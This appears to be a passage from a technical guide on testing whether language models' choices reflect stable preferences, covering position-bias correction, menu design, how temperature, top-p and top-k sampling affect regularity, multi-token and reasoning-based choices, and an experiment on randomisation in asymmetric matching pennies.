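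Buchanan and Foster use a simpler mirrored design, which presents every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped between "A" and "B" the second time. Option A always comes first, so the design can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, but it can remove their combined effect, called the position component below.

Suppose the log-odds for the first-listed portfolio are 2.0 when the safer one comes first and 1.2 when the riskier one does. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's, and at a temperature of 1 they equal the gap between the two logits. The position component helps whichever portfolio comes first. A preference for the safer portfolio helps the first-listed option in one order and hurts it in the other:

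$$\text{position} + \text{preference} = 2.0$$

$$\text{position} - \text{preference} = 1.2$$

Half the difference between the two figures gives a preference component of 0.4, and half their sum gives a position component of 1.6. Without the position component, the model would choose the safer portfolio with a frequency of 0.60.

Averaging the two frequencies gives a different answer. The model chooses the safer portfolio with a frequency of 0.88 (log-odds of 2.0) when that portfolio comes first. When the riskier one comes first, the model chooses it with a frequency of 0.77 (log-odds of 1.2), which leaves 0.23 for the safer one. The average of 0.88 and 0.23 is 0.56.

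The two corrections differ because the same change in log-odds moves a frequency less when it is near 0 or 1 than when it is near one half. A strong position bias pushes one frequency towards 1 and the other towards 0, where the preference has little effect on either, so their average moves towards one half. If the position component were 5 instead of 1.6, the average would be only 0.503, although the preference component would still imply 0.60. The average predicts what the model will do when the order is random. The frequency implied by the preference component estimates what the model would do if position had no effect, which nobody can observe directly.

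That estimate assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders. The model might instead pick whichever portfolio comes first some of the time and choose based on their content the rest of the time. The frequencies of 0.88 and 0.23 would then mean that it chooses by position 65% of the time and picks the safer portfolio in 66% of the remaining cases. Both explanations fit the data exactly, so a tester should report the two original frequencies along with any corrected one.

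A tester also can't measure the position component once and subtract it everywhere. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Qwen3 8B on average favoured the first option on one set of menus and the second option on another. The tester therefore has to present each two-option menu in both orders. With three options, the tester can average the log-odds between any two of them over all six orders. Each option then appears equally often in each position, so constant position effects cancel.

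The correction works best with token probabilities. If a model chooses the first option in all 20 sampled replies, the estimated log-odds are infinite, and the tester can't calculate the preference component. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, found five that followed list position in this way when choosing between two options at temperature zero. Four still did so at temperature 0.7. The fifth model's choices varied more, but prices and other features of the options explained little of the variation. Averaging over both orders would make such models look indifferent.

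### Which menus to include

Testing regularity requires comparing choices from a menu with choices from a larger menu that contains it. No pair contains a different pair, so a study that uses only pairs can't detect a violation, however many replies it collects. It can detect other problems, such as cycles.

In the three-ranking example from the first section, a was chosen over b with frequency 0.7 and over c with frequency 0.5. Regularity therefore limits a's frequency to 0.5 when all three options are available. A model with the same pairwise frequencies that chose a with frequency 0.6 from all three would violate regularity, but testing only the pairs would not reveal the violation.

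A violation of regularity is easier to see when the third option is plainly worse, like the assets Buchanan and Foster added. If the model almost never chooses it, the frequencies of the other two add up to nearly 100%, so any sizeable change in them raises one and violates regularity. A more attractive third option could hide the same effect by taking a large share from both.

A full test of three options needs four menus, the three pairs and the triple. If every order of the options gets its own prompt, that makes 12 prompts, or 5,760 replies at 480 per prompt. Four options need 11 menus and 60 prompts. The number of menus roughly doubles with each further option, so larger studies have to sample them. Chang and colleagues used 18 Apple Watches, which can form 262,125 menus of two or more. They tested all the pairs and triples and 3% of the menus of each larger size, a total of 8,807 menus.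 At 2,000 queries per menu, each model received about 17.6 million queries.

*PriceBench* used models' choices between two options to estimate how much they valued different features, then used these estimates to predict their choices from 300 menus of five options. The predictions were much better than chance for all five models tested. This suggests that the pairwise results apply to larger menus to some extent, but a model can be fairly predictable and still violate regularity on some menus.

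### Keeping prompts and orders separate

A tester should calculate the frequencies for each prompt and each order before averaging anything. If one model answers "A" 95% of the time to one version of a question and 5% of the time to another, and a second model answers "A" 50% of the time to both, the two models have the same average, even though the first model's answer depends almost entirely on the wording and the second's does not. Wasson and colleagues found that averaging can even make choices appear to follow a consistent ranking when the separate results do not.

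Chang and colleagues shuffled the watches at random for every query, which stops any one order from dominating the results. A tester who does this should save the order with each reply, because it can't be recovered from the totals. It is better to average the frequencies from each order than to pool the replies. If one order produced 100 valid replies and the other only 60 because of refusals, pooling them would give the first order more weight and leave some of the position bias in the result.

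## Working out what temperature and truncation do to a one-token choice

A measured choice frequency holds only for the sampling settings used in the test. For a one-letter answer, a tester who knows the frequencies at one temperature can calculate them for any other, along with the effects of top-p and top-k. The derivations in this section assume an idealised chooser that gives each option a fixed weight, whatever the other options are. Language models don't necessarily behave this way. But if a sampling setting makes even this chooser violate a condition for fixed preferences, the setting may also explain the same kind of violation by a language model.

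### Sampling as noise added to the logits

Instead of drawing a token from the softmax probabilities, software could add a random number to every logit and pick the token with the largest total. Proposition 2.1 of Buchanan and Foster states that the two procedures give each token the same probability if the totals are

$$U_i = u_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is the logit, *T* is the temperature, and each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. A draw from this distribution falls below *x* with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Its mean is about 0.58 and its standard deviation about 1.28. A computer can produce one by taking a random number *R* between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\ln(-\ln R)$.

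Suppose a chooser picks a, b and c with frequencies 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1. Only differences between logits matter, so the natural logarithms of the frequencies can serve as the logits. Suppose also that the random numbers for a, b and c are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise | −0.48 | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| Total at T = 1 | −0.99 | 1.05 | −1.94 |
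| Total at T = 0.2 | −0.61 | −0.75 | −2.23 |

At a temperature of 1, the noise lifts b above a. At 0.2, the same noise counts for a fifth as much, so a has the largest total.

The proof begins by fixing the noise on option *i* at some value *x*. Option *i* then beats option *j* if $\varepsilon_j$ is less than $x + (u_i - u_j)/T$. By the formula for the Gumbel distribution, the probability of this is

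$$\exp\left(-e^{-x}\,e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}\right)$$

The draws are independent, so the probability that *i* beats every other option is the product of these terms, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

$$\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}\Big)$$

The next step is to average this over all possible values of *x*, weighting each by the Gumbel density, $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$. The second factor of the density is exactly the term that the product would contain for $j = i$, because $e^0 = 1$. Including it extends the sum to all the options. If *K* stands for the full sum, then

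$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-Ke^{-x})\,dx, \qquad K=\sum_{j} e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{u_i/T}$ gives

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

which is the softmax formula.

Computer scientists call this result the Gumbel-max trick. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) also proves it, as a way of sampling text from a model. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) describes a different method as the most common way to draw from a list of probabilities: looking up a single random number on an interval, as described earlier. The Gumbel method needs a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. Both methods produce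 the same frequencies, so the proof doesn't show that a model forms a ranking before it answers.

### How the noise produces a ranking

Once the noise is drawn, the totals rank all the options. At a temperature of 1, the ranking in the example is b-a-c, so the chooser takes b from any menu that includes it and a from {a, c}. If the logits stay the same for every menu, a single distribution over rankings accounts for the choices from every menu. Temperature sampling with fixed logits is therefore a random utility model.

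Softmax sampling is also a Luce rule. *A\* Sampling* (2014) shows that within any subset of the options, the one with the largest sum of score and Gumbel noise follows the softmax formula for that subset. The probability of a complete ranking comes from filling the places in order, each time choosing among the remaining options in proportion to their weights. If a, b and c have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ranking a-b-c has probability 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) uses the same extension of the Gumbel-max trick to draw several tokens without replacement.

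| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| a-b-c | 0.450 |
| a-c-b | 0.150 |
| b-a-c | 0.257 |
| b-c-a | 0.043 |
| c-a-b | 0.067 |
| c-b-a | 0.033 |

The three rankings with a above b have a total probability of 0.667, which matches the Luce rule's 0.6/0.9 for the menu {a, b}.

Independent noise from another distribution would also rank the options on each draw. Normally distributed noise, which Thurstone used, gives slightly different frequencies from a Luce rule. *A\* Sampling* cites a known result that only Gumbel noise gives softmax frequencies on every subset of the options.

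A single ranking, a-b-c, disturbed by noise could produce the chooser's frequencies, and so could a draw from six rankings. We therefore couldn't tell which explanation is right from the replies, however many we collected.

### When the menu changes the logits

Proposition 2.1 applies to one prompt at a time. Changing the menu changes the prompt and therefore the logits. The new logits give a different distribution over rankings, so there may be no single distribution that fits all the menus.

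The logits can change a lot. Buchanan and Foster added a plainly worse asset to a pair and scored how stable the odds between the original two were, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. Average scores ran from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a single comparison, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds, enough to move a frequency of 70% to 97% or to 13%. At 0.92, it would move only to 73% or 67%.

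Each menu needs its own prompt. If a tester instead describes all three options in one prompt, discards the probability of "C" and rescales the other two to get frequencies for the pair, the results will always follow a Luce rule, because they all come from the same three logits, and any model would pass a test based on them.

### Converting frequencies between temperatures

When one softmax probability is divided by another, the sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

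$$\ln\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \frac{u_i-u_j}{T}$$

Halving the temperature therefore doubles the log-odds, and doubling the temperature halves them. Positive log-odds stay positive, so the order of the options doesn't change. To convert frequencies from a temperature of 1 to a temperature of *T*, a tester raises each one to the power 1/*T* and divides by the sum of the results. At a temperature of 0.5, the frequencies 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.46 gives the first row of the table.

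| Temperature | a | b | c | Log-odds of a over b | Probability of ranking a-b-c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

As the temperature rises, the top option is always chosen less often and the bottom option more often. A middle option can rise and then fall, as b does here, climbing to about 0.34 at a temperature of 4 and then falling back towards a third. The chooser follows a Luce rule at every temperature, so changing the temperature never violates regularity when the logits are fixed. If the logits shift with the menu, the temperature can affect the result of a regularity test.

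At temperature zero, the chooser ranks the options by their logits and picks the highest. If two options tie for the highest logit, the softmax formula approaches an even split between them as the temperature falls, but Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding typically picks the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "A" is number 32 and "B" is number 33, so software with this rule would always choose "A" in a tie between them.

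The conversion is valid for one prompt and one order of the options, but not for an average. In the earlier example of position bias, the model chose the safer portfolio 88% of the time when it came first and 23% when it came second, an average of 56%. At a temperature of 0.5, those frequencies would become 98% and 8%, an average of 53%, whereas applying the conversion directly to the 56% average gives 61%. Lowering the temperature here makes the answer in each order more predictable but brings the average closer to an even split, because it strengthens the position bias along with the preference.

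Variant spellings of a label cause a similar error. Suppose the token "A" has a probability of 30%, "A" with a space before it has 30%, and "B" has 35%. The model chooses A in 63% of valid replies at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 it chooses A in 48% of them, and at zero it always chooses B, which is the single most probable token. The order of the tokens hasn't changed, but the order of the options has. Buchanan and Foster give the combined logit for a label with several spellings as

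$$T\ln\sum_r \exp(u_r/T)$$

where *r* runs over the spellings. Because this combined logit itself depends on the temperature, a tester has to convert each spelling separately and then add.

Temperature also limits how well sampled choices can measure the strength of a preference. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much each model's logit rises with one unit of utility, which they set equal to one percentage point of expected return when the risk term is constant. The estimates ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. At a temperature of 1, one unit multiplies the odds by 1.04 for Llama and by 4.4 for Gemma. Gemma would need a temperature of about 38 to respond as weakly as Llama does at 1. Choices depend only on the estimate divided by the temperature, so a tester who doesn't know a hosted model's temperature can't tell a weak preference from a high temperature. Risk aversion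 is easier to recover because it is the ratio of two effects on the odds, so the temperature cancels.

### Why top-p can violate regularity

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, including those that aren't valid answers. Suppose "A" and "B" together have 99.99% of the probability at a temperature of 1, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally. At a temperature of 2, the two letters together would have only about 30%. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), operators almost always combine temperature with truncation to avoid sampling these unlikely tokens.

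Top-p sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In an example from Google's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B. At a temperature of 1, rescaling gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

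The number of options top-p keeps depends on the weights of all the options, so adding one can bring back another that top-p had discarded. For example, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.58, a chooser with weights of 6 for a and 4 for b keeps only a, which has a probability of 0.6. Adding c with a weight of 1 lowers a's probability to about 0.545, which is below 0.58, so the chooser keeps b as well.

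| Menu and stage | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, before top-p | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| {a, b}, after top-p | 1 | 0 | – |
| {a, b, c}, before top-p | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| {a, b, c}, after top-p | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

When the options are {a, b}, a's share of 0.58 meets the top-p threshold by itself, so the chooser never takes b. Adding c lowers a's share to 0.55, which is below the threshold, so top-p keeps b as well. The frequency of b rises from 0 to 0.40, although the chooser never takes c. The weights never change, but these frequencies violate regularity, so no distribution over fixed rankings can produce them.

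A top-p of 0.58 is unusually low. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range, where the effect is smaller. With fixed weights, adding an option can raise another's frequency by at most 1 − *p*. An option that top-p discards has a share of at most 1 − *p*, because the options above it add up to at least *p*. If a new option brings it back, the options above it stay too, so its rescaled share still can't exceed 1 − *p*. Options that top-p had kept before gain nothing when *p* is at least one half.

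The largest possible rise is therefore 5 percentage points at a top-p of 0.95 and 10 points at 0.9. Even a 5-point rise is easy to detect when the starting frequency is zero. In 200 replies, an option with a frequency of 0.05 would appear about ten times, while a discarded option would never appear.

The result also depends on whether the software applies temperature or top-p first. With frequencies of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for a, b and c, a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.85, applying temperature first gives a and b a total of 0.81. That is below 0.85, so top-p also keeps c, which now has a frequency of 0.19. If top-p comes first, a and b total 0.90, so top-p removes c and the chooser never takes it. Hydari and Iqbal define top-p with temperature first. Google's description suggests the reverse, because it discards C and then uses temperature to select between A and B.

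*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested top-p in its usual form and with temperature applied last. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.3, the reported benefit of top-p was 9.0 in the usual form and 30.5 with temperature last. At a temperature of 0.7, the figures were 3.5 and 2.5. One would expect a large difference at high temperature, because applying the temperature first lets more low-probability tokens through the cut.

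### Why top-k can pass regularity and still fail

Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank, so applying it before or after top-k gives the same result.

With fixed weights, top-k always satisfies regularity. If a new option doesn't make the top *k*, nothing changes. If it does, it either joins the existing options or replaces one with a lower weight, and either way the remaining options are chosen less often.

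The choices can still be incompatible with any distribution over fixed rankings. Suppose *k* is 2 and there are four options, a, b, c and d, whose weights are nearly equal but decrease slightly from a to d. Given any two options, the chooser keeps both and picks each about half the time. Given any three, it discards the one with the lowest weight and picks each of the other two about half the time. It therefore picks d about half the time from {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}, but never from a set of three.

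Suppose a distribution over rankings produced these frequencies. Since the chooser never takes d from {a, b, d}, no ranking with positive probability could place d above both a and b. The same holds for a and c, and for b and c. Each ranking could therefore place d above at most one of the others, so "d above a", "d above b" and "d above c" would be mutually exclusive events. But the choices from pairs give each event a probability of about one half, so their total would be about 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1.

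The total is still impossible when the weights are further apart. With weights of 15, 14, 13 and 10, the chooser takes d from the three pairs with frequencies of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.43, which add up to 1.25.

This failure requires at least four options when *k* is 2. With only a, b and c, and weights close enough to treat as equal, giving the rankings a-c-b and b-c-a a probability of one half each reproduces every frequency. Option c then beats each rival half the time without ever ranking first among the three. Even with four options, checking regularity on every menu would not reveal the failure, so the test has to combine frequencies from several menus.

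Fixed rankings can explain the choices at both extremes of top-k. When *k* is 1, the chooser always takes the available option with the highest weight, as it would with a single ranking. When *k* covers the whole vocabulary, the sampler still follows the Luce rule, which a mix of rankings can reproduce. When *k* is 3, the same four options again produce a contradiction. The chooser never takes d from all four, so no ranking can place d above all the others. But it takes d about a third of the time from each of the three menus that contain d and two rivals. No ranking can put d first in more than one of these menus, since d would then be above all the others. The three probabilities add up to one, so every ranking must place d above exactly two rivals. Then d would beat each rival two thirds of the time, but the chooser takes d from each pair only half the time. The same argument works for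 any larger *k* with *k* + 1 nearly equal options, so a top-k of 20 would need 21. Variant spellings can produce the contradiction with fewer options, since "A" and "a" take up separate places in the top 20.

### Which default settings matter

Common default settings can produce some of these effects. Google's documentation for Firebase, its platform for app developers, gives 0.95 as the default top-p for Gemini models. *Content generation parameters* recommends starting with a temperature of 1.0, and its sample request sets top-p to 0.95 and top-k to 20. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 removes the less likely of two options if its probability is 5% or less, so a 96–4 split yields the more likely option every time.

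Open models often come with their own defaults. Together AI, which hosts open models, says in *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* that it takes these from a configuration file published with each model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the file sets the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9.

The Llama settings distort frequencies more than you might expect from either number. If the software applies temperature first, a 70–30 split becomes about 80–20, and an option with a frequency of 21% or less in a two-way choice at temperature 1 is never chosen, because cooling reduces its share to 10% or less and top-p then removes it.

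These defaults can also make a chooser with fixed weights violate regularity. With weights of 8 for a and 2 for b, cooling raises a's share from 80% to 91%, so top-p discards b. Adding an option c with a weight of 1 lowers a's share to 88%, so top-p keeps b, which is then chosen 9% of the time. A tester could easily mistake b's rise from 0% to 9% for evidence against stable preferences.

AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1, a range of 0 to 1, and an optional top-p setting for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud. According to Anthropic's notes for November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values for temperature, top-p and top-k, but text generated with them may lack the company's watermark. OpenRouter reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores all three settings. When a model ignores them, an outside tester can't turn off any truncation the provider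 applies.

Where the service allows it, the safest choice is a temperature of 1 with top-p set to 1 and top-k disabled. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* recommends sampling from the unmodified distribution for studying the model's own probabilities. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 for this reason, and Foster notes that disabling both forms of truncation leaves the full distribution in place. The request should state these values explicitly, because the service may apply a default to any setting left out.

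If the service returns token probabilities from before truncation, a tester can use them to check whether truncation is active. An option with a 4% probability should appear about 20 times in 500 replies at a temperature of 1. If it never appears, the sampler is almost certainly discarding it.

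## Handling longer answers and choices made after reasoning

The formulas in the previous section apply when the model chooses with a single token. But the name of an option may take several tokens, and a model that reasons first may write thousands of tokens before it names an option. The software applies the temperature to each token separately, which can affect the final choice in ways that don't arise with a single token.

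### Token-level and answer-level temperature

Suppose a model has to name a place. Its first token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "Boston" with probability 0.4. If the first token is "New", the next is "York" with probability 0.55 or "Jersey" with probability 0.45. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.33 for New York and 0.27 for New Jersey, so Boston is the most likely answer at 0.40.

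A temperature of 0.5 could apply here to each token or to the complete answer. Token-level temperature, which ordinary sampling software uses, squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them before drawing the token. "New" then has a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, and "York" follows it with a probability of 0.60. Answer-level temperature squares the probabilities of the three complete answers and rescales them once.

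| | Boston | New York | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-level temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Answer-level temperature 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

When the choice is a single token, changing the temperature never changes which tokens are more likely than others. Here, "New York" becomes more likely than "Boston" once the token-level temperature falls below about 0.72, and at zero the model always answers "New York". Answer-level temperature keeps the original ranking, so at zero the model would always answer "Boston".

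*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two methods differ and explains why. Token-level temperature adds the probabilities of all answers that begin with a token, then raises the total to a power. Answer-level temperature raises each answer's probability to that power first, then adds the results. For "New", the first method gives (0.33 + 0.27)² = 0.36 and the second gives 0.33² + 0.27² = 0.18. "Boston" gets 0.16 either way. Low token-level temperatures therefore favour openings that leave several continuations possible.

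A formula shows how large the effect is. If $p_t$ is the original probability of an answer's token at step *t*, its probability under token-level temperature is

$$\prod_t \frac{p_t^{1/T}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t=\sum_v p(v\mid \text{text so far})^{1/T}$$

where *v* runs over every token that could come next. Answer-level temperature has the same numerator but divides every answer by the same total. At temperatures below 1, $Z_t$ equals 1 if the next token is certain and shrinks as the possible tokens become more evenly matched. After "New" it is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Dividing by this nearly doubles the weight of New York, from 0.109 to 0.216, which takes it past Boston's 0.16.

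Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that token-level and answer-level sampling can produce nearly disjoint distributions even when answers are only two tokens long. In one case of their construction, a model starts with "a" 10% of the time and always continues it the same way. The other 90% of the time, it starts with "b" and continues in one of 8,100 equally likely ways. At a temperature of 0.5, token-level sampling starts with "a" about 1% of the time, while answer-level sampling does so about 99% of the time.

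Multiplying token probabilities gives the correct frequency for each full answer at a temperature of 1. At other temperatures, a tester has to apply the previous section's conversion to the probabilities at each step and then multiply. It is easy to multiply first and convert the products instead, but that applies temperature to whole answers and gives frequencies that ordinary sampling won't reproduce.

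Karan and Du studied answer-level sharpening as a way to improve reasoning. Nobody can sample directly from the sharpened distribution, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible text. Their program instead writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that compares the two versions' probabilities. They report that on mathematics, coding and science questions, this method nearly matched, and sometimes beat, models trained by reinforcement learning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained a model to match the sharpened distribution more closely than such samplers do, and found that the gains were noisy and specific to certain models and tasks.

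### Options that share a first token

Token-level temperature can also make a chooser with fixed preferences violate regularity. Suppose a chooser's fixed weights for whole answers are 0.33 for New York, 0.27 for New Jersey and 0.40 for Boston. At a temperature of 1, it follows the Luce rule. The table shows how often it picks New York at other token-level temperatures, without and with New Jersey as an option.

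| Temperature | New York from {New York, Boston} | New York from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

At temperatures of 0.5 and below, adding New Jersey as an option makes the chooser pick New York more often, which cannot happen under any distribution over fixed rankings. New Jersey's weight makes "New" more likely than "Boston" at the first step, and "York" is then more likely than "Jersey" at the second. Applying temperature to whole answers would follow the Luce rule at every temperature.

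Numbered menus carry the same risk when options such as 2 and 23 share a first token. Single-token labels avoid the problem. If the options need longer names, a tester can sample at a temperature of 1, where the two kinds of temperature have the same effect.

### Reasoning as a mixture of texts

When a model reasons before it answers, it first draws a reasoning text and then makes a choice that depends on that text. If *r* is a reasoning text and *M* is the menu, the frequency of option *i* is

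$$P(i\mid M)=\sum_r P(r\mid M)\,P(i\mid r,M)$$

In a hypothetical version of the portfolio question, 60% of the model's reasoning texts focus on safety, and after these it picks the safer portfolio 95% of the time. The other 40% focus on return, and after these it picks the safer portfolio 10% of the time. Overall, it picks the safer portfolio with frequency 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. A tester who sees only the final answers might take 61% for a weak preference for safety, although each kind of reasoning leads to the same choice at least 90% of the time.

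There are too many possible texts to compute the sum exactly, but a tester can estimate it by sampling complete replies. To find where the variation comes from, the tester can save several reasoning texts and draw the final letter many times from each. If the letter never changes within a text but differs between texts, the variation comes from the reasoning stage.

It may be possible to find the point where this happened. Zhou and colleagues argue that a reasoning text contains a few consequential decisions, such as which method of proof to try, each followed by many tokens that work out the details. They look for these decisions where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. To test this on mathematics problems, they kept the text up to a chosen point and regenerated the rest 16 times, comparing points where uncertainty rose sharply with points where it did not. They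 conclude that sharp rises are a useful guide to the decisions. Applying the same procedure to a choice would show where the final letters begin to diverge.

The one-token conversion doesn't work for choices made after reasoning, because lowering the temperature changes the probabilities of the reasoning texts as well as the final letter. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts also differs from sharpening those of the choices. If three texts, each with a probability of 0.2, lead to A and one with a probability of 0.4 leads to B, A has a frequency of 0.6. Squaring and rescaling the frequencies of the two choices would raise A to 0.69. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the four texts would lower it to 0.43, because A's probability is divided among three of them. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) criticises the usual tests of answer-level sharpening for not showing how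 probability is spread over reasoning paths and answers. Taking a majority vote over several reasoning texts changes the frequencies in yet another way.

### When reasoning fits fixed rankings

Choices made after reasoning follow a random utility model if two conditions hold. First, each kind of reason has the same probability of coming up on every menu. Second, given the reason, the AI model chooses by a ranking, or a distribution over rankings, that is the same on every menu. The exact texts will always differ between menus because they discuss different options, so the first condition has to apply to groups of texts that use the same standard. For example, suppose safety decides the choice 50% of the time and gives the ranking a-b-c, return decides it 30% of the time and gives b-c-a, and low fees decide it 20% of the time and give c-a-b. The choice frequencies are then those in the first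 section's table.

The first condition fails if the menu affects which reasons come up. Suppose a is a safe portfolio and b is a riskier one with a higher return. With only these two, half the texts focus on safety and half on return, so the model chooses each portfolio half the time. Now add c, which is far riskier than b and has a slightly lower return. Because c is so risky, 80% of the texts now focus on safety. Texts about safety still rank the portfolios a-b-c, and texts about return rank them b-c-a. The model never chooses c, but it now chooses a 80% of the time instead of 50%.

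This violates regularity, even though every choice follows one of two sensible, fixed rankings. I hesitate to call such a system incoherent, since people also think more about danger when someone has just mentioned it. But a tester who measured only choices between the two options would badly mispredict the choice among three.

### A game that calls for random choices

A chooser can also vary its choices deliberately. Foster used asymmetric matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses, to test whether language models randomise on purpose. One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Each cell of the table lists Row's prize first.

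| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *ku*, *u* | *u*, 2*u* |
| Bottom | *u*, 2*u* | 2*u*, *u* |

The base prize *u* was \$10, \$100 or \$1,000, and the multiplier *k* was 2, 4 or 8. No money changed hands.

In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other gains nothing by favouring either action. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column expects *pu* + (1 − *p*)2*u* from Left and 2*pu* + (1 − *p*)*u* from Right, which are equal when *p* is one half. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects *qku* + (1 − *q*)*u* from Top and *qu* + (1 − *q*)2*u* from Bottom, which are equal when *q* is 1/*k*. A bigger prize for Row should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

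Foster ran three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) with and without reasoning, and three hosted models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) only with reasoning. The prompt stated both players' prizes but did not mention equilibrium or suggest randomising. Foster tested each situation in the 12 versions described earlier, which vary the letters and the order of the actions.

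With reasoning, all six models chose according to their own prize. At a multiplier of 8, they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies, while equilibrium requires 50%. People made the same mistake in the original experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, where 96% of subjects chose Top.

The models' large apparent improvement at a multiplier of 2, where they chose Top as Row in 49% to 50% of replies, came from the experimental design. Top came first in half the versions of the prompt, and the models nearly always chose whichever action came first. As Row, Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies, Nemotron in 1,438, Qwen in 1,432, and the hosted models in 348 to 355 of 360. Two replies to the same prompt agreed 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, whereas two fair coin flips would agree half the time.

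Column's choices show how choosing for different reasons in different replies can look like deliberate randomisation. At multipliers of 4 and 8, Haiku chose Left in 19% and 17% of replies, not far from the equilibrium values of 25% and 12.5%. Foster read 20 of these replies. In the ten where Haiku chose Right, it picked the action with the larger equilibrium probability, and in the ten where it chose Left, it broke a tie by looking at the two players' joint earnings. Haiku didn't use the equilibrium probabilities to randomise in any of the 20. The sample is small, and Anthropic provides only summaries of Haiku's reasoning, so the choices may have had other causes.

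The reasons the models mentioned also depended on the prizes. When the multiplier rose from 2 to 8, the share of Gemma's replies as Row that called the choice arbitrary fell from 41% to 1%, and the share that mentioned combined or total earnings fell from 85% to 48%. Foster changed the prizes here, not the number of options, and a word search can't show whether a reason decided the choice. Still, the same reasons may not come up equally often on every menu.

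### What temperature did to the game

Foster varied the temperature only for the open models' immediate answers, over a planned range of 0.25 to 2. Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95% of an initial batch of replies were valid. Gemma failed this check at 2, Qwen at 1.5 and Nemotron at 1.25, so there are no results at 2. In the table, the less common action is the one the model chose less often for a given version of the prompt. Each cell gives the figures at the lowest and highest temperatures kept.

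| Model | Temperatures | Less common action | Left as Column at *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 9% to 31% | 57% to 54% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 to 1.5 | 1.5% to 7% | 28% to 32% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 18% to 36% | 59% to 54% |

Raising the temperature made the answers to each prompt less predictable, as the softmax formula implies. It did not bring the models close to the 12.5% equilibrium in the last column, and Gemma moved further from it. Sampler noise pushes a choice between two letters towards an even split whatever the prizes are, whereas a player randomising deliberately should set the odds according to the opponent's incentives. Row's choices are a poor test of this difference because Row's equilibrium is also an even split.

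### Choosing with a stated probability

A model might fail at the game because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't carry out the ones it picks. Foster therefore ran a second task with no opponent and no prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

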